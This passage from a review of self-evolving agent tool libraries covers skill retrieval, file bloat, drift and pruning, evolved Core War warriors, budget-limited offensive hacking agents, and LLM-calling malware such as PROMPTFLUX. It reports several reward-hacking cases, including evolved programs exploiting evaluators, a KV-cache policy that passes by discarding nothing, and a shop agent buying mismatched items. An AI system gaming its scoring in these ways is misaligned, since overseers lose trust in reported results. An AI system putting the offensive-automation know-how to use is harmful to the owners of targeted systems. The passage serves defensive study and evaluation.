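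The timing of the search matters too. TrackRL searches for general advice once, at the start of a task, and for advice on the next action at every turn, using what the model has just observed. Finding the loader would require the second kind of search, because the worker can't tell from a question about calcium readings that the header is on row six. It has to open the workbook before it can know that it needs the loader.

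Retrieval can miss the right tool. To continue the illustration above, suppose a search includes the right tool among its three results 95% of the time. The worker then ends up with the right tool about 95% of the time, compared with 82% when it sees all 200. If the search finds the right tool only 80% of the time, showing all 200 gives slightly better choices but uses many more tokens. A missed tool does less harm when the worker can still write its own code.

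This kind of search should work for callable tools because it compares only descriptions. But a worker that finds the right tool must still call it with the right inputs, so good retrieval may raise success less for tools than for advice.

### How fast skill files grow

Narrowing the choice doesn't help if the entries keep getting longer. In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much skill files grew as agents revised them after feedback on their work. After five rounds, the files were 5.6 times their original length on a web search benchmark, 3.1 times on research-level mathematics and 6.7 times on spreadsheet tasks, with a reported average of about 5.2.

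How fast files grow depends heavily on the setting. In a separate experiment on the mathematics benchmark, files grew to only 2.5 to 3.7 times their original length over 16 rounds, depending on the model. Growth can also be useful. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the longer file gave better results than both the original file and no file.

Some of the new text is repetition. An agent that overwrites a source file by mistake may add the same warning to the introduction, three branches of the procedure and an example. SkillZip has a model break the skill file down into its required parts, such as the conditions for using it, the order of steps, the inputs each program needs and the format of the output. It then looks for a shorter version that still covers all of them. If the model cannot confidently identify what a passage requires, SkillZip copies it unchanged.

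Sharing a repeated passage saves space only if the definition and the references to it take fewer tokens than the copies. Five copies of a 60-token checking routine take up 300 tokens. Defining the routine once, with a 10-token heading and five 8-token references, takes 110 tokens and saves 190. For a 15-token warning that appears twice, a heading and references of the same lengths would bring the total to 41 tokens, compared with 30 for the two copies.

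SkillZip shortened evolved files by 31.2% on average without lowering the mean score, which was 0.577 with the shortened files and 0.570 with the full ones. Results improved in five of the nine combinations and got worse in four, with the largest drop (2.5 points) on web search. A file that had grown to 5.2 times its original length would still be about 3.6 times that length after such a cut, so either most of the added text isn't repetition or the method misses much of the repetition.

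Merging new text as it arrives works better than cleaning up later. When Bai and colleagues applied SkillZip at every round of the 16-round experiment, the files grew to 1.6 to 1.9 times their original length, and accuracy was the same as without compression or slightly higher. When they switched it on at round 8, one model's file ended at 2.6 times its original length, compared with 1.9 times when compression ran from the start.

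These results concern skill files. For callable tools, the nearest equivalent is to move repeated code into a shared function, as programmers commonly do. This has the same advantage but adds the risk that a bug in the shared function will affect every tool that calls it.

### Merging duplicate entries

Duplicates also make it harder to tell which entries work. If two skills give almost the same advice, each gets about half the trials, so the uncertainty about each is about 1.4 times as large. TrackRL therefore rejects a new skill if its similarity to any existing skill is 0.90 or more.

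That check is riskier for programs. A library might need both a loader for Excel workbooks and one for plain-text tables, even if their descriptions are nearly identical. Two tools might also do the same thing despite having quite different descriptions. A system can get better evidence by running both candidates on the same files and comparing the results. If the results differ only on workbooks with merged cells, the system can keep the version that handles them and add any test cases from the other.

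### Drift through many small edits

An edit can help with the task that prompted it and still make the library worse. After many such edits, the library may be less general, less compact or less correct, which researchers call library drift.

Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) studied drift in written rules for a small model with fixed weights in *SKILL-KD*. When the small model fails a task, a stronger model attempts it. Another agent compares the two trajectories and writes a change to the rules, and the small model tries again. The change can enter the library only if the small model now succeeds, and the agent gets up to three attempts. Every accepted change has therefore helped on at least one task, so the drift Shi and colleagues found did not come from edits that were useless from the start.

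They describe three forms. One is case-specific drift, in which the agent keeps editing a rule to fit the latest example. For instance, one rule covered how the model should copy numbers from scanned documents. An early edit made the model keep the unit in answers such as "10 mg". A later edit made it drop units that the question had already given, and another changed how it treated currencies. Each edit was reasonable, but the agent making it couldn't see which earlier cases the rule was meant to handle.

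Skill-bloat drift occurs when a library accumulates incidental detail. On spreadsheet tasks, the library grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for specific cells, such as P6:Q6, that are unlikely to help with any other workbook.

Destructive-update drift occurs when an edit overwrites something that worked. For example, one rule described how to calculate a bonus across income tiers, including how to read currency values and apply each tier's upper and lower limits. A later edit turned it into general advice to write runnable code instead of pseudo-code. This fixed a failure but weakened the guidance on bonuses.

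SKILL-KD counters drift with an edit history. For each change, it stores the type of operation (add, modify, delete or skip), the text, the reason and a link to the trajectories behind it. Before changing a rule, the agent can look up the cases that led to it. In the document example, SKILL-KD produced two stable rules, one for leaving out units that the question specifies and one for keeping currency symbols that appear in the document. On the spreadsheet tasks, it merged the repairs into six rules totaling 522 words.

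The table compares libraries built with and without access to this history.

| Benchmark | Rules without history | Rules with history | Score without history | Score with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 17 | 15 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 50 | 6 | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 9 | 9 | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics) | 5 | 4 | 27.4% | 54.8% |
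| ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) | 4 | 4 | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The spreadsheet result is consistent with bloat doing harm. The mathematics result isn't, because the score doubled while the number of rules hardly changed. A version of the system without the reruns also scored 27.4% on mathematics. There were only 35 training problems, so the difference may be due to one or two good rules that the full system happened to find. Each score also comes from a single evaluation run.

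These forms of drift occur in text, but each has a counterpart in code. A loader might end up with a header-detection threshold tuned to the last workbook that failed, a growing list of exceptions for named files, or a rewrite that handles several sheets but no longer handles blank rows. Drift is easier to catch in code than in written rules, because the system can store the workbook that prompted each revision as a test and rerun all the tests before it accepts the next revision.

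The need for these tests grows with the number of revisions. If each revision has a 3% chance of breaking something unnoticed, a tool with 14 revisions, like TEAL's catalogue search, has a 35% chance of containing at least one such fault. The system should also keep old versions so it can return to one that worked. Any tools that call the loader may need to stay on its old version for a while, since a change to its output format could break them even if the loader itself is correct.

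### Rules for deleting entries

Someone has to decide when an entry has stopped earning its place, and systems use quite different evidence for this.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete | None | The library keeps growing |
| Delete entries that contribute less than average | Trajectories in which the model used them | A useful entry can look poor beside better ones |
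| Delete entries that do harm | Matched runs with and without each entry | Small harms take many runs to detect |
| Retire entries that the model no longer needs | Success rate without the entry | Ignores savings in time and tokens |
| Delete the worst entries when the library is full | A ranking | Noisy estimates can remove useful entries |

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to plan tasks and use short written tips, and deletes tips that contribute less than average. The training aims to make the model choose each sequence of steps in proportion to its reward, so that several good approaches stay in use. The "flow" through a step is the amount of this reward-weighted probability that passes through it. A tip's contribution is high if the model uses it at steps with a lot of flow.

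The rule compares the logarithm of a tip's flow with the average across the library. If three tips have flows of 8, 4 and 1, their logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0, with an average of 1.16. The last tip is 1.16 below average, and the system will delete it if this persists. If the other two tips had flows of 0.5 and 0.25, the same tip would be 0.69 above average and would probably stay.

In one 250-step training run, the system created about 63 tips and finished with 11. The library grew to 22 tips by step 50, shrank to 8 within five steps, then grew to 18 by step 130 before shrinking to 10. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that creating many tips and pruning them works better than steady growth. The counts alone don't show that, because they don't measure how the model would have done with the about 52 tips it deleted. The additions and deletions also come from trajectories in which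 the model chose to use a tip, without matched runs that leave it out.

Rules of this kind keep whatever raises the score. For a simulated online shop, one of the highest-ranked items they kept is an instruction to buy a product even if none of its options match the request, because a partial match earns some reward and going back to the search page had always earned none. A real customer might prefer the agent to keep looking.

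### Finding out what one entry contributes

TrackRL tries to measure what each skill adds. This is difficult because a poor skill can get credit for successes that came from a good one used alongside it. A skill for hard tasks can also look worse than it is. Suppose the worker answers 70% of ordinary questions correctly but only 40% of the harder ones where it uses the loader. The loader looks harmful, even though the worker might get only 20% of those right without it.

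TrackRL's training already runs each task eight times. In most of these runs, the system randomly shows each selected skill to the model or leaves it out, independently and with equal probability. If two of four runs succeed with a skill and three of four succeed without it, the difference for that task is −0.25. The skill's estimated usefulness, u, is the average of these differences over many tasks, with more weight on tasks where the runs are split more evenly between having the skill and not having it. Because both sets of runs are on the same task, difficulty doesn't distort the comparison, and choosing independently for each skill keeps one skill's effect from being consistently attributed to another.

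TrackRL removes a skill as harmful if it has at least 10 comparisons and

u + 2 × SE < 0

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The left side is an upper confidence bound, roughly the most favourable value of u that the evidence still supports. With equally weighted comparisons, SE is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. If about half of all runs succeed and each comparison has four runs on each side, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. For a skill that lowers success by an estimated 10 points, the numbers come out as follows.

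| Comparisons | SE | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | −0.10 + 0.221 = +0.121 | Keep |
| 25 | 0.070 | −0.10 + 0.140 = +0.040 | Keep |
| 64 | 0.044 | −0.10 + 0.088 = −0.012 | Remove |
| 100 | 0.035 | −0.10 + 0.070 = −0.030 | Remove |

A skill that lowers success by 30 points could be removed after the minimum of 10 comparisons, while one that lowers it by 5 points would need about 200.

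It may never get that many, because TrackRL reduces the weight of old evidence by 2% at every training step to keep up with changes in the model. With one comparison per step, the effective number of comparisons can't exceed 50, so a skill that lowers performance by a few points could stay for a long time. In an example that Zhu and colleagues traced, the system removed a skill at step 91, when its estimated usefulness had reached −0.11.

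The rule can also remove harmless skills. A skill with no effect has about a 2% chance of falling below the bound at any one check, and TrackRL repeats the check throughout training. Removal is permanent, because the system also rejects new skills that closely resemble a removed one. That seems too strict while the model is still changing, since advice that lowered its performance early on might help later.

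Zhu and colleagues report that TrackRL made most of its deletions to keep collections within a size limit, rather than through the harm rule or retirement. Each of its two collections has a soft limit of 300 skills. When a collection exceeds the limit, TrackRL deletes the lowest-ranked skills that have at least 10 comparisons and an estimated usefulness of zero or less, without applying a confidence bound. A skill that really adds 5 points would have about a one in three chance of such an estimate after 10 comparisons, so this rule probably discards some useful skills. It never deletes a skill with fewer than 10 comparisons, even if the collection temporarily stays over its limit.

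The method would work for callable tools, but the comparisons would take more work. TrackRL gets them with almost no extra work because training repeats every task anyway, while a deployed worker normally answers each question once. A developer could rerun a sample of questions with one tool hidden, or hide tools at random in ordinary use and accept that some answers will be slower or worse.

### Retiring what the model has learned

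A skill can also become unnecessary because training has taught the model to do without it. TrackRL estimates this "mastery" from the runs that leave a skill out. With c successes in n such runs, the estimate is

m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

and its standard error is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)). TrackRL retires a skill if it has at least 10 comparisons, u is zero or less, and m − 2 × SE is at least 0.5 and at least the model's usual success rate without general skills on that type of task.

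For example, 38 successes in 40 runs give m = 39/42, or 0.93, with a standard error of 0.04 and a lower bound of about 0.85. The skill can be retired if the model usually succeeds on 80% of such tasks, but not if it usually succeeds on 90%, because then the high success rate may only mean that the tasks are easy. The rule applies only to general advice about a task, since success without advice on a single step might have other causes. Retired skills can return if the model starts failing again.

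This rule would be a mistake for many callable tools. Suppose the worker always gets the right answer from a messy workbook, using 1,500 tokens without the loader and 300 with it. By TrackRL's measures, the loader's usefulness is zero and the worker's mastery is complete, so the rule would retire a tool that cuts token use by 80%. A version for tools would have to count steps or tokens as well as success.

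An agent whose weights never change can't outgrow a tool in this way, but its developers may replace the model with a stronger one. That would be a good time to repeat the comparisons, because a tool that made up for a weakness in the old model may only lengthen the new model's prompt without helping it.

### Models that come to depend on their library

When a model and its library develop together, the model can learn to rely on entries it could have done without. Zhu and colleagues tested each trained model with and without its library. The table shows ALFWorld success rates for models that started with no training on demonstrations.

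| Training method | With library | Without library | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no library | – | 58.6% | – |
| TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% | 5.4 |
| TrackRL without any deletion | 71.9% | 53.1% | 18.8 |
| SkillRL, which never deletes skills | 62.1% | 42.1% | 20.0 |
| D2Skill, which prunes from time to time | 57.0% | 52.3% | 4.7 |

The two methods that never delete anything have by far the largest gaps between performance with and without the library. When TrackRL was run without deletion, its model still did fairly well with its library, but once the library was removed it did no better than a model that had never had one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping skills indefinitely may leave a model reliant on outside guidance.

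The evidence is suggestive but limited. Each test had 128 games, so the 6-point difference between the two versions of TrackRL with their libraries is only eight games and could be chance. The 20-point difference without the libraries is much less likely to be chance, although another training run might give a different result. SkillRL's gap also disappeared when a different model wrote its skills, but training had largely failed there, and the trained model did worse with the library than without it. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code that calls the functions of simulated apps, TrackRL scored almost the same with its library (23.2%) as without it (22.6%).

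These are written skills, and the dependence arises because training changes the model's weights. Systems like TEAL and Voyager don't change the weights, so a worker that loses its library returns to its original ability. If developers also trained the worker while it used callable tools, it might stop learning to parse awkward workbooks itself. Relying on a calculator for long division is fine, but a worker that can't read a spreadsheet without one particular loader will fail whenever that loader does.

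## Evolving attack programs

An attack program is one that a system selects for defeating an opponent, a defence or a target system. Its test can change because the opponent may adapt after a defeat, and a program that used to win then starts to lose with no change to its code. By contrast, a workbook stays the same whichever loader reads it, so a loader that passes its tests today should pass them next month.

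A program can also win by exploiting a weakness peculiar to one opponent, much as a loader that always skips five rows can do well on workbooks whose headers are mostly on row six. And if opponents get stronger from round to round, scores from different rounds aren't comparable. A program that wins 60% of its battles in round eight may be better than one that won 80% in round two. To find out whether the programs are improving, researchers need to test them against a fixed set of opponents that the search never uses.

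The search can even go in circles. Suppose program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each new program only has to beat the latest champion, the search can go from C to B to A and back to C without making any overall progress.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied these problems with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, fight inside a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction per warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including each other's code, and the goal is to make opponents crash. Warriors are written in a language that works only in the simulator, so they can't run on a real computer.

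The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen has to keep running just to stay in place. Biologists use it for the idea that a species must keep adapting just to keep up with its rivals.

In a battle of N warriors over T steps, the surviving warriors share N/T points equally at each step:

fitness of warrior i = sum over steps of (N/T) × alive(i) / (number of warriors alive)

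where alive(i) is 1 while the warrior survives and 0 afterwards. Take two warriors in a battle of 80,000 steps, one of which crashes after 20,000. Each earns 0.25 points in the first quarter. The survivor earns another 1.5 in the rest and finishes with 1.75 points to the loser's 0.25. If both last to the end, they get one point each, a tie. The simulator averages 20 battles with random starting positions, because a warrior may win one battle by starting in a lucky place.

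The search begins with one warrior, w(0), and each round adds a champion:

w(t) = the warrior with the highest expected fitness against w(0), w(1), …, w(t−1)

In round three, for example, every candidate fights the starting warrior and the champions of rounds one and two, all in the same memory. Kumar and colleagues describe the aim as beating all earlier champions, but the highest scorer becomes the new champion even if it would lose to one of them. Each round adds one opponent and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the test changes less from round to round. By round ten, the newest champion is only one of ten opponents.

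Within a round, the search uses a MAP-Elites grid whose two axes are how many processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it covers. A process is a separate thread of running instructions, and a warrior stays alive as long as it has at least one. On average, warriors with many processes did best, probably because an opponent has to stop all of them. Among warriors with few processes, those that covered more memory did better.

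GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, writes the changes. Its prompt contains the parent warrior and a short manual for the language but no battle results, so nearly all the information about what works comes from selection. Larger models brought no significant improvement in early trials.

When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, which kept only the best warrior instead of a variety, results got significantly worse, especially in later rounds. This supports using an elaborate archive more clearly than the comparisons with simple search on mathematical problems did. A likely reason is that a small change to a warrior can turn a win into a loss, so the current best is a poor guide to where the next improvement lies. However, the experiment doesn't compare the grid with a method as simple as sequential sampling.

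### Specialists that win together

Before trying several rounds, Kumar and colleagues ran the search once against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people, with 1,000 iterations per opponent.

| Programs | Human-written warriors beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One warrior from a single attempt, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Best of eight attempts | 22.1% | – |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% | 96.3% (283 of 294) |
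| One evolved warrior, on average | – | 27.9% |

The figure of 283 includes every human-written warrior that at least one evolved warrior beat or tied, so it can be high even if every evolved warrior is weak. If each evolved warrior beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, ten of them would together beat or tie 1 − 0.721¹⁰, or about 96%. The average for a single warrior is a better measure of how good the warriors are, and it suggests that most had learned to beat the opponent they trained against and not much else.

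The table also overstates evolution's advantage over independent sampling, because eight attempts use far less compute than 1,000 iterations against each of 294 opponents. With the same compute, independent sampling would have done better than 22.1%, although nobody knows by how much.

### What further rounds changed

For the full method, the researchers started 96 separate runs from different human-written warriors. They measured each champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose with the number of rounds, even when candidates faced only the previous champion. A changing opponent can therefore make programs more general without candidates having to face a long series of earlier champions.

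Lengthening the memory from one past champion to ten prevented much of the circling, cutting the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets by 77%. One evolved warrior beat 80.1% of the human-written ones and beat or tied 84.5%, but the researchers picked it to show what the method can produce, and it isn't typical.

Over the rounds, warriors from runs that had started with different warriors came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each warrior's list of scores against the human-written warriors. The warriors' source code did not become more alike, judging by a numerical summary of the text. The runs were finding different programs that did similar things, which the researchers compare to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

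The effect is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and on the fitted trend full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Each run also settled down over time, partly because the setup makes the test itself change less and less. This does not as easily explain the growing similarity between separate runs.

Measuring generality takes 317 sets of battles per warrior, so the researchers checked whether the code alone could predict it. A linear model given a numerical summary of the code explained 46% of the variation in generality among warriors excluded from its training data. That might be enough to discard the worst candidates before simulating them, but not to pick a champion.

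### Agents that improve within a fixed budget

In Core War, the opponent changes while the researchers hold the method fixed. Tests of AI hacking ability can miss the reverse case, in which the target stays the same and the attacker improves the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent could improve this way on a small budget, without outside information or help from a stronger model.

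Hacking arguably suits self-improvement unusually well. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, so no separate evaluator is needed, and the possible profits can pay for a lot of computing. Success depends largely on whether the attacker can retry. An attacker with a copy of a program can retry indefinitely, while a live system may lock an account after a few failures.

| Form of improvement | What changes | When the attacker spends the compute | Needs a target that can be reset |
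|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing, the agent starts afresh | During the attack | Yes |
| More steps per attempt | The step limit | During the attack | No |
| Prompt refinement | The task instructions, after each failure | During the attack | Yes |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Before the attack | No |
| Workflow refinement | The program around the model | Before the attack | No |

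Workflow refinement is the method closest to a self-evolving tool system. A model reads earlier workflows and their scores, proposes a new one, and tests it on practice challenges. The workflow, which covers how the agent plans and uses its tools, carries over to new tasks, whereas repeated attempts at one target produce nothing the agent can reuse on the next.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The budget was less than $36, which covered eight hours on one H100 AI processor. In the main test, the agent had to find a piece of text hidden in each puzzle from a contest for high-school students. Wei and colleagues used 54 puzzles for self-training and workflow refinement and held out 36 for the final measurements.

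The original agent solved 58% of the 36 held-out puzzles in one attempt with up to 20 steps. The best use of the budget raised this to above 81%, or roughly eight more puzzles, but allowed many attempts.

Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal without making the agent any better. If c of n recorded runs on a puzzle succeeded, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them succeeds is

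pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeded in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance with one attempt and a 75% chance with four. For an attacker who can reset the target, that difference is real. For one who gets a single chance, it means nothing.

Prompt refinement did best. After a failed attempt, the model reads the trajectory and revises the instructions for the next one, which takes only one extra model call. This beat the same number of independent attempts, as expected when failed attempts contain useful clues.

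Self-training used only 33 of the model's successful trajectories from the practice puzzles. After five passes through them, the model did better on the held-out puzzles at every number of attempts. After ten passes, its solutions had become less varied, which lowered the success rate when it had many attempts. Workflow refinement also produced better agents, but progress was noisy. The reported score is the best average among the workflows tried, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain.

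Both methods use a lot of compute before the attack begins. When compute was limited, the largest gains came from using it during the attack, so they were mostly against targets that an attacker can reset.

A test that gives a fixed agent one attempt will understate what a determined attacker could do with the same model. Some developers' own tests in 2024 and 2025 allowed more attempts. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the evaluations they compared let the agent revise its prompts, train itself or redesign its workflow. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, show that it has levelled off, and assess resettable targets separately from live ones.

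The 40% figure doesn't mean 40% more successful break-ins, because in a contest every puzzle has a solution and nobody is watching for intruders. It isn't an upper limit either, since a real attacker could spend far more than $36 and add expert advice.

The scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that criminals had working attack code for a previously unknown software flaw, and Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. That task is much harder than a high-school puzzle. Evaluations in 2026 need much harder challenges to measure what the strongest models can do, and even on those, a single attempt by a fixed agent would understate the risk. It is unclear how much a stronger model would gain from spending the same $36, because a model that solves most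 tasks on the first attempt has less room to improve.

### Malware that asks a model for code

Some malware now calls a language model while it runs, and one sample prompts the model to rewrite the malware's code. Most of the public evidence comes from Google, which sees misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins for customers. Google also sells security products, but its reports separate experiments from real use fairly carefully.

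| Malware | What the model contributes | Status in Google's reports |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts for ransomware, written as it runs | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code for the second stage of an infection | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect files and system details | Seen in real operations |
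| QUIETVAULT | Help in searching an infected computer for passwords and keys | Seen in real operations |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Harmless filler code that hides the malware's purpose | Seen in real operations |

PROMPTFLUX is malware designed to rewrite itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes samples from June 2025 that prompt Gemini for a disguised version of their own code, to get past antivirus programs that recognise known files. One variant does this every hour. Some features were incomplete, the self-updating function was switched off in samples that Google examined, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. Google disabled the accounts and other assets associated with it.

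Google writes that PROMPTFLUX's author wanted a script that can "evolve over time", but evolution needs selection as well as change. Google describes no step in which PROMPTFLUX compares versions or checks that a new one still works. Suppose each rewrite had a 1% chance of breaking the program. A copy that rewrote itself every hour would have a 79% chance of still working after a day and an 18% chance after a week. Unchecked edits degrade a tool library in much the same way.

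Antivirus programs could still do the selecting. If such malware spread widely, they would remove the versions they recognised and the surviving versions would produce the next ones, so the malware would evolve without an evaluator of its own. This possibility is a reason to take the experiment seriously, but it requires malware that works and spreads, and PROMPTFLUX had not been shown to do either.

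The malware in real use does less. A Russian government-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL, which gets its commands from a model instead of carrying them in its code, and runs them without checking them. For CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, a model appears to have written filler code during development. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like a routine administrative script.

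A person probably ran HONESTCUE's cycle of variation, testing and selection. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes many slightly different samples that one user submitted to a public malware-scanning service. Google suspects that a single developer or small group was behind them and may have been testing what antivirus programs would catch.

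Attackers have since automated more of the testing. In the May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code for them. Google says this produces a larger arsenal than people could practically manage without AI. Such a stock of checked attack programs resembles a tool library. Other groups combined agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which suggests they were refining attacks before using them.

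In September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. But Google had investigated a case in which an attacker used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours, with the agents fixing problems as they arose.

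By November the assessment had changed. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* summarises the latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which reports a framework that analysed and exploited flaws with no human in the loop, and links it to activity against real websites. Other frameworks that attackers were using or testing adjust their tactics to the results. So real attackers now use automated proposing and testing. The newspaper's account doesn't mention an archive in which later attack programs descend from earlier successful ones, as the champions do in *Digital Red Queen*.

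### The same search for defence and attack

Developers can use automated attack search defensively, by attacking a system before they release it and fixing whatever fails. Google's agent Big Sleep looks for unknown flaws in software, and Google Threat Intelligence Group credits it with helping to find one that attackers were about to use. CodeMender, an experimental companion, writes fixes. Kumar and colleagues suggest using methods like theirs to test systems before deployment. Developers could also use the successful attacks to improve their defences, including evolved guardrail tools.

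Defenders have some advantage in this search because they own the system. They can copy it, reset it and let an agent fail repeatedly without consequences, while an attacker who faces a live system may get only one attempt. The advantage is much smaller for software that anyone can download, and Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can gather information about a target and build a copy to practise on.

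Specialised attack programs are useful to both defenders and attackers. A program that beats only one opponent is still a good test for a defender, because it exposes a particular weakness to fix. An attacker with a large enough collection doesn't need any single program to be general. In Core War, the specialists together handled 96% of opponents, so an attacker who could identify the opponent and choose the right program would nearly always do well. Real systems are far more complicated than Core War programs, but a defender still has to deal with every attack program, because a single one that works is enough for the attacker.

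The results on diversity may favour defenders a little. If separate searches tend to produce different code with similar behaviour, a defence that monitors what a program does should work better than one that looks for familiar code. Self-rewriting malware such as PROMPTFLUX supports the same conclusion, since its code changes while its purpose stays the same. Still, the convergence in Core War was weak, and malware authors can change behaviour too.

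The misuse concern is about skill as well as speed, because none of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested relies on expert knowledge of hacking. They could therefore help people who couldn't have improved an attack themselves. Kumar and colleagues also list real software exploits and biological viruses among the possible applications of their algorithm, alongside defences and drugs. Agents have also improved published algorithms for attacking language models' safeguards, mostly by recombining and tuning them, which raises the same concern.

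Keeping the search algorithm secret would probably achieve little, because the one in *Digital Red Queen* is deliberately simple and a competent programmer could rebuild it from a description. An attacker also needs a capable model and a realistic target to test against, and a finished collection of working attack programs would let them skip the search. Restricting access to such models, targets and collections seems more useful than restricting research on the method, and it would still allow experiments in closed worlds like Core War.

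Finding a flaw first also helps only if the fix is installed in time. According to Hindustan Times, Google warned in its November report that agents can work out from a security update which flaw it repaired, then write and test an attack on that flaw. Suppose that every ten days, half of the computers still missing an update install it. If attackers need two weeks to prepare, 38% of computers are still exposed when the attack is ready. If they need one day, 93% are. A defender who uses automated search to find more flaws may therefore also have to install updates much faster, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

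## When evolved programs exploit the score

An evolved program can score well by exploiting a weakness in its evaluator instead of doing the intended task, much as an attack program wins by exploiting a weakness in its opponent. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose the evaluator for the spreadsheet loader only checks that the right column names appear somewhere in the output. A loader that returns every cell in the sheet will pass on every workbook, because the column names are among the cells, but the worker will still have to find the header.

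The measured score has two parts:

measured score = value for the intended task + gap

A loader that reads 80% of workbooks correctly scores 0.8 with no gap. The loader that returns every cell is worth 0 to the worker but has a gap of 1, so it scores 1.0. Selection uses only the total, so it favours the useless loader. The problem tends to get worse late in a search, when real improvements are small and an exploit can still raise the score a lot.

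An evolved program can exploit a flaw in its scoring by accident. If one edit in 500 does this, a tool that goes through three rounds of repair has a 0.6% chance of producing an exploit, while a search with 1,500 candidates has a 95% chance of producing at least one. Selection then keeps the program because it scores well. A language model that can read the scoring code can also write a program to fit it.

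Repeating the test tends to lower a lucky score, but not one earned through an exploit. The loader that returns every cell passes every time, so testing it on more workbooks only makes it look more reliable.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the evolved code defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which few people would think to guard against.

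### How one exploit spreads

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt, because it can become a parent. Suppose an archive holds 19 honest programs that each score 0.6 and one exploit that scores 1.0. Under the score-weighted sampling described earlier, with a temperature of 0.1, the exploit is chosen as the parent about 74% of the time. Its descendants will often exploit the same gap in the scoring and also score highly. The table extends this example by adding copies of the exploit to the archive.

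| Exploits beside 19 honest programs | Share of parents at T = 0.1 | Share of parents at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 7% |
| 2 | 85% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 28% |

A higher temperature slows the takeover, but it also weakens the preference for good honest programs.

Choosing parents by rank doesn't prevent the problem. In Vesper, the top program on a full island supplies 70% of that island's parents, whatever the size of its lead, and regular copying of programs between islands spreads an exploit further.

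This happened on circle packing, a task whose solutions are easy to check. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper on it without the cheating detector, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The researchers later discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining program still matched the best legitimate score of about 2.636. Exploits can therefore fill the top of the ranking without ruining the result, perhaps because a good program appeared before they did, or because some parent programs still came from lower in the ranking.

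### An output that nobody measured

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains a much less obvious case. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache. The cache takes up a lot of space, so the researchers evolved programs that decide which tokens to keep. They used OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and scored candidates on tasks such as finding a stated fact in a long text.

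Each program scores the tokens, sorts them and returns the highest-scoring ones. At the strictest setting, it must discard 88% of them, which leaves about 491 tokens from a prompt of 4,096. In two of four runs, the model's edits removed the code that shortens the sorted list, so the program returned every token in a different order. The evaluator never checked the list's length, and a program that discarded nothing ranked best in the search.

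Poudel and colleagues noticed the problem because both runs scored too well, at 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model scores with its full cache. They inspected the tokens that each program kept, found that every token was still there, and traced the fault to the missing code. They restored the code, added a check on the length, and ran both programs again.

| Program | Reported score | Score when it discards 88% of tokens |
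|---|---|---|
| Best from one run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Best from another run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method | – | 69.2 |
| The researchers' own best program | – | 84.6 |

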